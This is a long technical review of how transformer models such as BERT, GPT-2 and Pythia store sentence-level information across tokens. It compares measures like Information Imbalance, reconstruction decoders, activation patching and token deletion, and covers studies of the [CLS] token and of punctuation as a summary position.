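*Information Imbalance* measures how well one set of vectors predicts another without choosing a property or training a probe. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, use it to compare languages, models and tokens. Take N sentences and let X and Y be the vectors at two of their tokens. For each sentence *i*, find its nearest neighbour according to X, *j\**(*i*). Then rank all the other sentences by their distance from *i* according to Y, and look up the rank of that neighbour. The measure is the average rank, rescaled:

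Δ(X → Y) = 2/(N − 1) × (1/N) Σᵢ rank of *j\**(*i*) in Y

Suppose each vector is a single number. For sentences A, B, C and D, X has the values 5, 6, 8 and 0, and Y has the values 7, 8, 5 and 0.

| Sentence | Nearest in X | Its rank in Y | Nearest in Y | Its rank in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | B | 1 |
| B | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| C | B | 2 | A | 2 |
| D | A | 2 | C | 3 |

The ranks in Y add up to 6, so Δ(X → Y) = 2/3 × 6/4 = 1. The ranks in X add up to 7, so Δ(Y → X) = 2/3 × 7/4 = 1.17. Lower values mean better prediction, so X predicts Y slightly better than Y predicts X. With only four sentences, perfect prediction gives 0.67 and chance gives 1.33. With 1,000 sentences, these values are 0.002 and 1.001, so researchers describe the scale as running from 0 to 1.

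The main advantage of Information Imbalance over measures such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is its asymmetry, since CKA gives a single number for both directions. Acevedo and colleagues also compared random vectors of 100,000 numbers with shorter vectors that contained only some of those numbers. CKA came close to its maximum even when the shorter vector contained a small fraction of them, while Information Imbalance still detected the difference. A component that all the vectors share does not affect Information Imbalance if it is calculated with straight-line distance, because adding the same vector to every point leaves the distances unchanged.

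The measure's weakness is that it compares whole vectors. If the sample contains film reviews and recipes, two tokens may give the same neighbouring sentences because both reflect the topic, even if only one encodes the sentiment. Acevedo and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing sentences with their translations, which share a meaning but few words. They also left out the last two tokens, which were consistently punctuation and would have made the vectors similar for trivial reasons. When they shuffled the translations so that the pairs no longer matched, the measure rose to about 1 at every layer, as it should.

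A high value between tokens T₁ and T₂ is ambiguous because it can arise from exclusive-or coding or from the tokens specialising in unrelated properties. In both cases, the tokens are unrelated to each other, so neither predicts the other's neighbours.

### Reconstructing the text from one vector

Another approach is to train a decoder to write out the text from a single token's vector. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, combine a token's vectors from all layers into one vector, eᵢ, and pass it to a trainable copy of the original model. The score is the loss on the text that came before the token:

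Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

A low score means the decoder can recover the preceding text well. Because the method combines all the layers, it cannot show which layer holds the information. The formula also sums the loss over the whole preceding text, so a fair comparison between tokens has to account for the length of that text.

The decoder can also use what it has learned about language to fill gaps with likely words. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) shows why a baseline is essential. A decoder that read one vector from a small transformer trained on next-word prediction recovered 5.0% of the tokens in texts of up to 512 tokens, compared with 4.7% when the transformer was untrained, so training had added almost nothing that this decoder could use. For Llama, Qwen and BERT models, Badger's decoders recovered 35–40% of the tokens in 16-token texts but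 only 5–6% in 512-token texts. The figure for BERT on 16-token texts rose from 40% to 72% when the texts came from mathematical web pages.

Poor reconstruction may also be due to the decoder. Badger trained a transformer to compress texts into a vector, from which its own decoder recovered the text with 43% accuracy. A new decoder trained on the same frozen vectors reached only 34%. Reconstruction scores, like those of other probes, are therefore lower bounds on the information a vector holds. They also measure recovery of the full wording, the most demanding sentence-level property, so a token may hold a text's sentiment even if no decoder can recover the text from it.

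### Erasing and swapping vectors

Interventions test what the model itself relies on, whereas all the measures so far test what an outside observer can read. A token's vector is *necessary* for an output if the model fails without it, and *sufficient* if the model succeeds with that vector but without the other candidate vectors.

Suppose a model can compute S from whichever of the two tokens is available. With copying, each token is sufficient and neither is necessary. With specialisation, T₁ is both necessary and sufficient, and T₂ is neither. With exclusive-or coding, both tokens are necessary and neither is sufficient. To distinguish a redundant token from an irrelevant one, the experimenter also has to erase both tokens together, or keep one and erase the other.

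The simplest way to erase a vector is to set it to zero, but a zero vector may never have occurred in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the vector with an average over many sentences disrupts the model less. Experimenters can also swap in the vector from a second sentence with the opposite sentiment. If the output switches to the second sentence's sentiment, the vector was enough to control it. Under copying, however, the other token still holds the original sentiment, so the output may not switch even though either token would be sufficient alone. Under exclusive-or coding, replacing one token's vector with the corresponding vector from a randomly chosen sentence changes the answer only half the time.

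The effect of erasing a vector also depends on the layer. When researchers erase the vector at "film" in layer 6, attention may already have copied its contents to other positions, and may copy them back in layer 7. If the erasure doesn't hurt performance, that shows only that the model didn't need that vector at that layer. Deleting the word from the input, as Razzhigaev and colleagues did with punctuation and common function words, avoids this problem but changes the text. Any drop in performance might then come from losing the word rather than from losing what its vector stored about the rest of the sentence.

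The table sets out which arrangements each measure can distinguish.

| Measure | Can tell apart | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate information minus joint information | Copying and exclusive-or coding | Equal redundancy and synergy give 0, as specialisation does |
| What each token adds to the other | Copying, specialisation and exclusive-or coding | A weak joint probe misses complementary information |
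| Cosine similarity | None reliably | Shared directions raise it and different codes lower it |
| Training on one token, testing on another | Copying in a shared code and specialisation | Tokens that hold different parts in one code can pass |
| Information Imbalance | Copying and the other two | It compares whole vectors, not a chosen property |
| Reconstruction from one vector | Tokens with much and little recoverable wording | Scores depend on the decoder and on how predictable the text is |
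| Erasing tokens singly and together | Copying, specialisation and exclusive-or coding | It detects only what the model uses at that layer |

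## Does BERT's [CLS] token hold anything that ordinary words lack?

Researchers have compared [CLS] with other tokens on hundreds of tasks, and it rarely outperforms them. In the broadest comparison, BERT's [CLS] had its clearest advantage on the task its designers trained it for, predicting whether one stretch of text follows another. For most other properties, an average over the ordinary tokens was as good or better. Single ordinary tokens did well on some properties and badly on others.

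### [CLS], an average and a random token

Nastase and Merlo represented each sentence in three ways: by its [CLS] vector, by the average of its ordinary tokens' vectors, and by the vector of one randomly chosen token. The random token is the stricter test of what ordinary words carry, because an average can combine information spread across several tokens. They used four encoders without fine-tuning: multilingual BERT, multilingual RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra. DeBERTa handles a token's content and position separately, and Electra was trained on a different task, detecting which tokens in a text another model had replaced.

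They first measured cosine similarity, despite its faults, on 1,000 sentences in each of six languages. In all four models, the random token's vector was very close to the average. The [CLS] vector was quite far from both in every model except RoBERTa, and almost at right angles to them in DeBERTa and Electra.

Nastase and Merlo then ran FlashHolmes, a benchmark of 216 tasks in morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning, with a linear probe for each kind of vector. The table gives the average scores for three of the models (higher is better).

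| Model | Vector | Morphology | Syntax | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Average | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.463 |
| BERT | [CLS] | 0.698 | 0.705 | 0.449 |
| BERT | Random token | 0.559 | 0.577 | 0.398 |
| DeBERTa | Average | 0.871 | 0.795 | 0.436 |
| DeBERTa | [CLS] | 0.740 | 0.622 | 0.373 |
| DeBERTa | Random token | 0.652 | 0.596 | 0.374 |
| Electra | Average | 0.904 | 0.819 | 0.474 |
| Electra | [CLS] | 0.878 | 0.774 | 0.460 |
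| Electra | Random token | 0.696 | 0.615 | 0.409 |

In Electra, [CLS] and the average scored within 0.05 of each other, although they were nearly perpendicular. The random token was close to the average in direction but scored about 0.2 lower on morphology and syntax. Ranking [CLS] and the random token by their cosine similarity to the average therefore put them in the wrong order.

The differences in semantics are smaller partly because all three vectors gave the same score, to three decimals, on many of those tasks. For example, BERT scored 0.678 with each vector when the task was to tell whether a participant in an event is sentient. The choice of sentence vector had no effect on these tasks, probably because they concern particular words in the sentence. It also had no effect on many discourse and reasoning tasks. The averages for those two groups were close together and, Nastase and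 Merlo suspect, close to what a probe would score without useful information.

The random token did worst on tasks where the evidence was local. On one task about agreement between determiners and nouns (as in "this film" and "these films"), BERT scored 0.755 with the average, 0.752 with [CLS] and 0.549 with the random token. Most tokens may lack this information. But a random token's vector also reflects its own word and position, which differ from sentence to sentence, and this irrelevant variation may make the information harder for a linear probe to extract. The scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

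On whole-sentence sentiment, BERT scored 0.425 with the average, 0.237 with [CLS] and 0.133 with the random token. The average also had a large lead in RoBERTa and Electra, but not in DeBERTa. An average can also reflect words like "superb" and "dull" that indicate sentiment without any context, so this result doesn't show that the ordinary tokens represented the sentiment of the whole sentence.

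RoBERTa's [CLS] did far worse than the others, averaging 0.339 on morphology against 0.667 for the averaged tokens and 0.521 for the random token. Many of its scores were close to 0.333, the macro-averaged F1 a probe would get by always giving the same answer on a task with two equally common answers. A possible reason, reported in *BERT-JEPA* (2026), is that RoBERTa's [CLS] vectors are nearly identical for all sentences. Their cosine similarity is about 0.997 between unrelated sentences in one language, slightly higher than the 0.992 between translations of the same sentence.

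The small differences that remain can still be informative. When Storer and Zimmerman plotted RoBERTa's [CLS] vectors along their main directions of variation, questions separated from other types of sentence. Questions have the most distinctive syntax, so they are easy to detect, but the separation shows that the vectors hold some information about the sentence.

BERT's [CLS] vector did clearly better on next-sentence prediction, scoring 0.615 while the average and the random token both scored 0.429. Most of the other models' vectors also scored 0.429, which suggests that this was the floor. One of them was RoBERTa's [CLS] vector, which wasn't trained on this task. BERT's training therefore seems to have put information in [CLS] that a linear probe couldn't detect in the ordinary tokens.

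### How perpendicular vectors can share a code

Two nearly perpendicular vectors can hold the same information in the same form. Suppose the [CLS] vector is (10, 0, *s*) and the vector for the word "film" is (0, 10, *s*), where *s* is 1 for praise and −1 for criticism. Their cosine similarity is 1/101, or about 0.01. But the third number gives the sentiment in both vectors, so a probe that reads only that number works on either one.

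Nastase and Merlo used 4,004 English sentences to look for a shared code of this kind. Each sentence had a subject, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase. The subject and the prepositional phrases could each be singular or plural, and the verb agreed with the subject. This gives 14 patterns, of which two have no prepositional phrase, four have one and eight have two.

Their system compressed a sentence's vector from 768 numbers to five, then used those five to build a vector for a different sentence with the same pattern. It succeeded if the result was closer to that sentence than to any of seven sentences with other patterns. Guessing would succeed about one time in eight, or 0.125. They trained the system on one kind of vector and tested it on all three, with these average F1 scores over three runs:

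| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Electra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | [CLS] | 0.896 | 0.789 | 0.227 | 0.955 |
| [CLS] | Average | 0.910 | 0.793 | 0.130 | 0.971 |
| [CLS] | Random token | 0.919 | 0.792 | 0.139 | 0.966 |
| Average | [CLS] | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.174 | 0.999 |
| Average | Average | 0.999 | 0.936 | 0.325 | 0.997 |
| Average | Random token | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.327 | 0.999 |
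| Random token | [CLS] | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.163 | 0.999 |
| Random token | Average | 0.998 | 0.895 | 0.233 | 0.998 |
| Random token | Random token | 0.997 | 0.886 | 0.221 | 0.997 |

In BERT and Electra, a system trained on random tokens identified the pattern from [CLS] almost perfectly, and a system trained on averages did just as well on random tokens. The scores would have been well below 1 if each token had covered only some of the sentences, so almost any token must have held the whole pattern, in a form it shared with [CLS]. If anything, the [CLS] vectors were the hardest to learn from.

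Linear probes can score poorly on a vector that holds a good deal of information about its sentence. They scored close to the floor on RoBERTa's [CLS] vector in many FlashHolmes tasks, but the system trained on averages scored 0.943 on the same vector.

The test doesn't show whether DeBERTa's tokens encode the pattern in the same way, because the system couldn't read it well even from the kind of vector it was trained on. DeBERTa's scores ranged from 0.130 to 0.327, although its averaged tokens had done well on the FlashHolmes syntax tasks. Nastase and Merlo suggest that DeBERTa's separate handling of content and position organises its vectors differently.

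The sentences also followed a few simple templates, and Nastase and Merlo acknowledge that more complex structures might reveal differences between the vectors. In earlier work they cite, sentence vectors held clues such as phrase boundaries and grammatical number, rather than the pattern as an abstract whole. A system could assemble the pattern from these clues. The near-perfect scores on these simple sentences are therefore compatible with the random token's weaker results on FlashHolmes, which covers a much wider range of constructions.

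### What fine-tuning can teach another position

Most users of BERT fine-tune it, and then the choice of token position hardly seems to matter. In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) fine-tuned an English BERT model on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark for language understanding. They compared the usual method, which classifies from the final [CLS] vector, with one they call max-pooling. Their max-pooling selects the whole vector of the single token with the largest norm (length), which might be a word, a punctuation mark or [SEP]. The term usually means taking the largest value in each dimension across all tokens, which mixes several tokens into one vector.

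The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which BERT was frozen and only two new layers on top of it were trained.

| Task | What the model judges | [CLS] | Longest vector | BERT frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one text supports or contradicts another | 83.2 | 83.4 | 54.5 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 90.1 | 89.8 | 73.5 |
| QNLI | Whether a text answers a question | 88.7 | 90.0 | 69.1 |
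| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 88.8 | 88.1 | 19.7 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 77.9 | 77.9 | 69.6 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 67.5 | 56.3 | 59.6 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 94.8 | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 53.1 | 58.2 | 0.0 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for STS-B and CoLA, which use correlations multiplied by 100.

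On seven of the eight tasks, the longest vector did about as well as [CLS] or better, but on RTE it scored 56.3 against 67.5 for [CLS]. Chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since [CLS] scored between 64.6 and 67.5 with five random seeds. The gap may exist because RTE has the smallest dataset, or because next-sentence prediction had already trained [CLS] to compare two texts. But MRPC is also a small dataset of sentence pairs, and the two vectors scored the same there. There is only one score for the longest vector, so a bad training run could also explain its low RTE result.

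Fukuhata and Kano conclude that other tokens' vectors contain information equivalent to that in [CLS]. This is a reasonable description of the fine-tuned models, but it doesn't show that pretraining stored the same information in both places. Fine-tuning adjusted all of BERT's layers to produce an answer at whichever position the classifier read. With BERT frozen, accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.8% to 78.4%, and the CoLA score fell to zero, no better than chance, even though the frozen model had an extra trainable layer on top. Much of the information the classifier read from the fine-tuned vectors was therefore not available to it before fine-tuning. Finding out what pretraining stored at each position would require comparing the two vectors with BERT frozen.

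Another of their results suggests that fine-tuning puts the answer into the vector. They tried thousands of random pairs of dimensions from the fine-tuned [CLS] vector and picked the pair that did best on validation data. That pair gave 94.2% accuracy on new film reviews, almost as high as with all 768 dimensions.

Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) had seen five years earlier that position matters little in a fine-tuned model. In *PoWER-BERT*, they took the final prediction for film reviews from positions other than [CLS]. Accuracy fell by an average of only 1.2 points from 92.43%, and varied little from position to position. They describe making this change when running the model, which suggests that they had trained it to give the answer only at [CLS]. If so, the other positions came to hold the answer without being directly trained to, as one would expect from a network that applies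 the same weights at every position. However, they also padded short texts to a fixed length, so some of the positions may have held padding instead of words.

Goyal et al. (2020) found that BERT's token vectors become more alike as they pass through the layers, which they attributed to "diffusion of information". Their method, PoWER-BERT, therefore discards vectors along the way, keeping those of the tokens that receive the most attention in each text. In one example with 128 positions, it kept 80 vectors after the first layer, 50 after the fourth, 20 after the ninth and 3 after the last. The method made BERT up to 4.5 times faster with less than 1% loss of accuracy.

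That is good evidence that the later layers don't need most of the vectors, but weaker evidence that those vectors were copies of one another. [CLS] might already have held the relevant information from a token before the model discarded it, and some of the vectors discarded early were probably padding. The vectors also weren't interchangeable in the early layers. When Goyal and colleagues removed one token at a time, the model's answers changed more often if the token had received a lot of attention than if it had received little. This effect was weaker in later layers.

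### Single words before fine-tuning

Two other studies from 2020 avoided the problem of fine-tuning by probing single words in a frozen BERT model. In *Contextual and Non-Contextual Word Embeddings*, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta (2020) tried to predict 68 properties of a sentence, including its length, the share of each part of speech and the depth of its syntactic tree. They took vectors from the first token, the last token, two tokens in between and [CLS] in 23,943 English sentences. The scores are rank correlations between predicted and true values, averaged over the 68 properties. The middle column gives results from the fifth of BERT's 12 layers, which had done best in their earlier tests.

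| Vector | Layer 5 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Two inner tokens | 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Last token | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| [CLS] | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Every ordinary token scored higher than [CLS] overall, although [CLS] was slightly better than the others for simple features such as sentence length. Word2vec vectors, which ignore context, scored only 0.13 to 0.24 for the same four tokens, so the information in BERT's single-word vectors must have come largely from the rest of the sentence.

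The last token's lead is harder to interpret. This token is usually a punctuation mark, and the property that gained most from reading single words was how often full stops occurred. Its position also reveals the sentence's length, and many of the 68 properties depend on length. Length alone had an average correlation of 0.38 with them. The two inner tokens still slightly outscored [CLS], even though their positions don't reveal where the sentence ends.

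Miaschi and Dell'Orletta also found that combining Word2vec vectors over a whole sentence worked about as well as combining BERT's, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.53. Word2vec vectors don't depend on context, but their sum can still show how many verbs a sentence has, because each verb adds to it. A good score for an averaged vector is therefore not evidence that any one token holds information about the others, so single-token scores are more useful for this question.

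Slack, Hardey and Al Moubayed (2020), in *On the Hierarchical Information in a Single Contextualised Word Representation*, tested how far a word's vector reflects sentiment beyond that of the word itself. They used film-review sentences in which people had rated each word, each phrase and the full sentence on a five-point scale from negative to positive. They used a linear probe on one word's vector to predict the rating of the word, of the smallest phrase that contained it (its parent), of the next phrase up (its grandparent), and of the whole sentence.

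| Vector | Word | Parent | Grandparent | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (no context) | 90.27% | 60.28% | 47.53% | 28.81% |
| BERT layer 1 | 92.84% | 60.64% | 48.90% | 37.07% |
| BERT layer 9 | 89.76% | 63.35% | 53.94% | 40.82% |
| BERT layer 12 | 88.33% | 62.69% | 53.29% | 42.16% |

In deeper layers, a word's vector predicts the word's own sentiment slightly less well and the sentence's sentiment better. The best layer for the word's own sentiment was the first, for the two smaller phrases it was the ninth, and for the whole sentence it was the last. In the film example, the vector at "film" would increasingly reflect that the film was not good. But 42% is well short of the 54.7% that the best system of the time achieved using every token. That system was trained on the task, so the gap overstates what a single word lacks, but the study gives no reason to think that each word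 holds the full sentiment.

### Properties that depend on particular tokens

Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, concluded instead that BERT tends to encode a property in specific tokens. They trained probes on the average of a sentence's token vectors, leaving out [CLS]. They then measured how the probability of the correct answer would respond to a small change in the average, and took the dot product of this gradient with each token's vector to calculate how much that token had contributed to the answer.

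The influential tokens made linguistic sense. They were endings such as "##ed" and "##s" for the tense of the main verb, and "a", "an" and "##s" for whether the object was singular or plural. The piece "##s" can mark a plural noun or a present-tense verb, and in the higher layers its vectors formed separate clusters for the two uses. In those layers, information about sentence length came mostly from [SEP] and the full stop.

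Mohebbi and colleagues also ran two tests that didn't depend on the probe. When they swapped two adjacent words, the vectors of those words changed much more than the others. When they reversed two clauses, turning "the glass broke and i cut myself" into "i cut myself and the glass broke", the vector at "and" changed while the other words' vectors barely did. Detecting the reversed clauses requires some understanding of events, since both versions are grammatical. If the oddity of the whole sentence shows up mainly at "and", then an ordinary word holds that specialised information.

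Nastase and Merlo's benchmark included the same four tasks, so their random-token scores help show how far the information is confined to these tokens. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of BERT.

| Property | Average | [CLS] | Random token | Most influential tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 0.885 | 0.883 | 0.844 | Verb endings |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 0.841 | 0.828 | 0.786 | The swapped words |
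| Number of the object | 0.791 | 0.737 | 0.660 | "a", "an", "##s" |
| Two clauses reversed | 0.623 | 0.649 | 0.555 | "and", "but" |

Tense is nearly as easy to read from a random token as from the average, so the verb ending can't be the only place that holds it. The same is true of swapped words, to a lesser degree. A probe on the average relies on the tokens with the strongest signal, so other tokens could still hold weaker copies. But for reversed clauses, a probe on a random token did little better than guessing, which would score about 0.5. That fits Mohebbi and colleagues' finding that the other words hardly change.

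BERT's [CLS] also did better than the average at detecting reversed clauses. Mohebbi and colleagues found the same in layers 8 to 12 of their own model, where [CLS] led by one to four percentage points. The average equalled or beat [CLS] almost everywhere else. The other three models in Nastase and Merlo's results did not show this advantage. Judging whether two clauses are in the right order resembles judging whether one text follows another, so the advantage may be a side effect of next-sentence prediction.

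A probe that learned how much weight to give each token at every layer also favoured particular tokens. Niu, Lu and Penn trained it for *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, with the weights in each layer adding up to 1, and repeated the training with 20 random seeds. For nine of ten properties, the probe usually gave the most weight to the same token at every layer: the verb for tense, the relevant noun for number, the swapped words, or the conjunction between reversed clauses. For sentence length it was [CLS], which Mohebbi and colleagues had excluded. The exception was the depth of the syntactic tree, for which the probe favoured prepositions in the lower layers and nouns and punctuation higher up. Because the weights must add up to 1, a probe that has found one good source gains little from giving weight to copies of the same information. The weights therefore show where a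 property is easiest to read, but other tokens may hold it too.

### How abstract is the sentence vector?

All these studies tested for properties chosen in advance, so they couldn't show what the sentence vector mainly reflects. In *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) started from the vectors instead. They ran 6,507 sentences through BERT, found the directions in which the [CLS] vectors varied most, and read the sentences at the two ends of each direction to see what they had in common. They used the output of an extra layer that BERT applies to [CLS] for next-sentence prediction.

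One direction accounted for more than half of the variation, and three accounted for 76%. The sentences at the ends of these directions were alike mostly in length, use of rare words and type of text. One group consisted of short conversational replies such as "Yeah, I bet." and another of short quotations without a verb like "said". The third direction correlated with sentence length at 0.57. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that [CLS] is tuned to the kinds of sentence that occur in particular contexts, which helps with next-sentence prediction, and that meaning seems largely irrelevant to it.

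They found much the same at an ordinary word, the main predicate of each sentence, which they had expected to hold information from the rest of the clause. In layer 3, its vectors varied mostly with the choice of common verbs such as "have" and "know". By layer 11, the main direction of variation again correlated with sentence length (0.57), and sentences at one end of it were technical instructions, including recipes.

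The directions of greatest variation may leave out a property such as sentiment. A probe could still find it along a direction in which the vectors vary only slightly, as happened with phrase patterns in RoBERTa's nearly identical [CLS] vectors. Nikolaev and Padó note that they judged the sentences by eye and looked only at the extremes. Still, their results make it risky to treat distances between untuned [CLS] vectors as differences in meaning, since two vectors may be far apart mainly because one sentence is longer.

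## Do language models gather a sentence's meaning at its punctuation?

In a decoder, the full stop is a natural place to gather a sentence's meaning because it is the first token that can reflect the whole sentence. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a model might benefit from accumulating such information in one place. A comma could do the same for a clause. But the architecture doesn't require this. After "The film was not good.", a later token can get the negative judgment from the full stop or attend to "not" and "good" directly.

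Models process the ends of sentences differently from other positions. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) tracked how a model's vectors change from one token to the next in stories. The path of these vectors straightens at the last word of a sentence, and the largest jump comes just afterwards. The vectors therefore reflect the boundary in some way, but only interventions can show whether the model stores information about the sentence there and uses it later.

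### Sentiment at commas and full stops

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) proposes that models gather sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas, full stops and some nouns, and later read it from there. The paper calls this the "summarization motif" and compares it to a [CLS] token that emerges without anyone adding one. It studies the GPT-2 and Pythia families of decoders, in which sentiment lies mostly along a single direction, from negative to positive.

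Tigges and colleagues' main test used short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, had to complete a sentence such as "John feels very". The researchers measured how much higher it scored "excited" than "nervous", or the reverse. They then copied vectors from the model's run on a story with the opposite preferences into the original run, a method called *activation patching*.

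They copied what each position contributes through attention, the V*x*ⱼ in the earlier formula, and kept the attention weights fixed so that the model could not respond to the change by attending to other tokens. Replacing the phrases that stated the preferences, but not their commas, reduced the model's preference for the right word by 38%. Replacing only the commas reduced it by 37%, and replacing both reduced it by 75%. The model therefore relied on the commas about as much as on the phrases.

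Tigges and colleagues next inserted irrelevant text after each preference, for example about a man's red hat. They divided the effect of replacing the full stops by the effect of replacing the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 tokens in between, the full stops had 15% more effect than the original phrases. This fits the idea that a model uses nearby words directly but relies on a summary for more distant ones. The ratio between the two effects would also rise if the phrases lost influence and the full stops did not, so it doesn't show that the model used the full stops more in absolute terms. Tigges and colleagues call these results a first step, and 22 tokens is a short distance for a model that processes thousands.

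Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews, using only those that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Accuracy fell to 62% when they removed the sentiment direction from every token and to 82% when they removed it only from the commas, so the commas accounted for almost half of the direction's effect. The strength of the model's preference for the right answer fell by 71% when they removed the direction from every token and by 18% when they removed it only from the commas, so by that measure the commas accounted for about a quarter. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the damage was specific to sentiment. But the researchers did not compare the commas with a similar number of other neutral words, such as "the", so the experiment doesn't show whether commas are special.

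### Reconstructing and deleting small words

Razzhigaev and colleagues used their reconstruction test to compare many kinds of token from Wikipedia passages in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Reconstructions were best from punctuation marks and determiners such as "the", good from prepositions, and worst from nouns and adjectives.

Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use these minor words to aggregate memory or overall meaning. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. A noun's vector also has to represent the noun's own meaning, which helps little in reconstructing the text before it. The result for determiners counts against a special role for sentence ends. "The" usually begins a phrase, so a model that gathered context only at the end of each unit of meaning would not gather it there.

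The researchers tested whether these tokens matter to the model by deleting them from the prompts of two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong hides the facts needed for an answer in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Stop words" are common function words such as "the" and "and". In the last column, GPT-4o deleted only the stop words and punctuation that it judged unnecessary to the meaning.

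| Benchmark and model | Original | No punctuation | No articles | No stop words | No stop words or punctuation | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
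| BABILong, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 38.6 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| BABILong, Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| BABILong, Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Deleting punctuation lowered scores by about one point on MMLU and three to five on BABILong. This pattern is consistent with punctuation helping models retain information from long texts, but deletion also removes grammatical cues, which could lower scores by itself. Without full stops, the model has to infer where one fact ends and the next begins, and without prepositions, "moved to the kitchen" and "moved from the kitchen" become identical. The text also becomes unlike the model's training data.

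The results for articles support this objection. Determiners were among the best tokens for reconstructing context, yet deleting articles usually did little harm, and Llama-3-8B's BABILong score rose by 0.1 points. The amount of context a token holds is therefore a poor predictor of the damage from deleting it.

Razzhigaev and colleagues had GPT-4o make the deletions to address the problem of lost meaning, and scores still fell. But on BABILong, these deletions lowered Mistral's and Qwen's scores slightly more than deleting every stop word and punctuation mark did. GPT-4o was supposed to delete only some of those tokens, so the loss of the tokens' vectors can't easily explain the larger drop. GPT-4o may have changed the texts in other ways, or the differences may be noise.

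### Leaving the text intact

A better test keeps the text unchanged and restricts which earlier tokens later ones can attend to. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without retraining it, using GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Each token could attend only to the first three tokens, the 256 nearest ones, and any earlier separators, meaning punctuation marks, tabs and line breaks.

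| What the model could read in distant text | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every token | 77.8% |
| Separators | 77.2% |
| Every fourth token | 72.7% |
| Every fifth token | 70.4% |
| Nothing, but with 380 nearby tokens instead of 256 | 70.9% |

The four restricted versions kept about the same number of tokens, so the separators were more useful than the same number of tokens chosen by position. The problem would usually fit within the 256 nearest tokens, so the distant text was probably mostly the worked examples. The test therefore shows that separators preserve what the model needs from those examples, which may be much less than their full content.

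Chen and colleagues also hid a fact in a long text and asked the model for it later. With their method, the model could usually retrieve the fact, even though it had kept only what it had stored at any separators in that part of the text. A version that kept no distant separators failed. This is more direct evidence that separators can hold content from the text around them.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) found that, at a distance of 80 tokens, adding a comma reduced GPT-2's probability for the target word only about a quarter as much as adding a random token did. Commas worked best at clause boundaries. But a comma at a clause boundary is also ordinary English, unlike a random token, so this experiment has the same weakness as deletion.

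### Zeroing and swapping vectors

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues directly compared three decoders: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), a DeepSeek model (1.3 billion) and a Gemma model (2 billion). They fine-tuned all three on RuleTaker, a dataset of simple logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Each answer is true, false or unknown. The fine-tuned models were 93–96% accurate.

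They then set vectors to zero, one layer at a time. They zeroed everything except the full stops and question mark to test whether those marks were sufficient, and zeroed only the marks to test whether they were necessary. GPT-2's layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Model | Layers where the marks were sufficient | Layers where they were both sufficient and necessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 |
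| DeepSeek | First and last | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

Much of GPT-2's result comes from the question mark, which was necessary and sufficient by itself in the last five layers. The question mark ends the prompt, and a classifier built on a decoder usually reads its answer from the last token. If this one did, GPT-2 had to place the answer there by the last layer, whatever the token was. We can therefore learn little about punctuation itself from the late layers. The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

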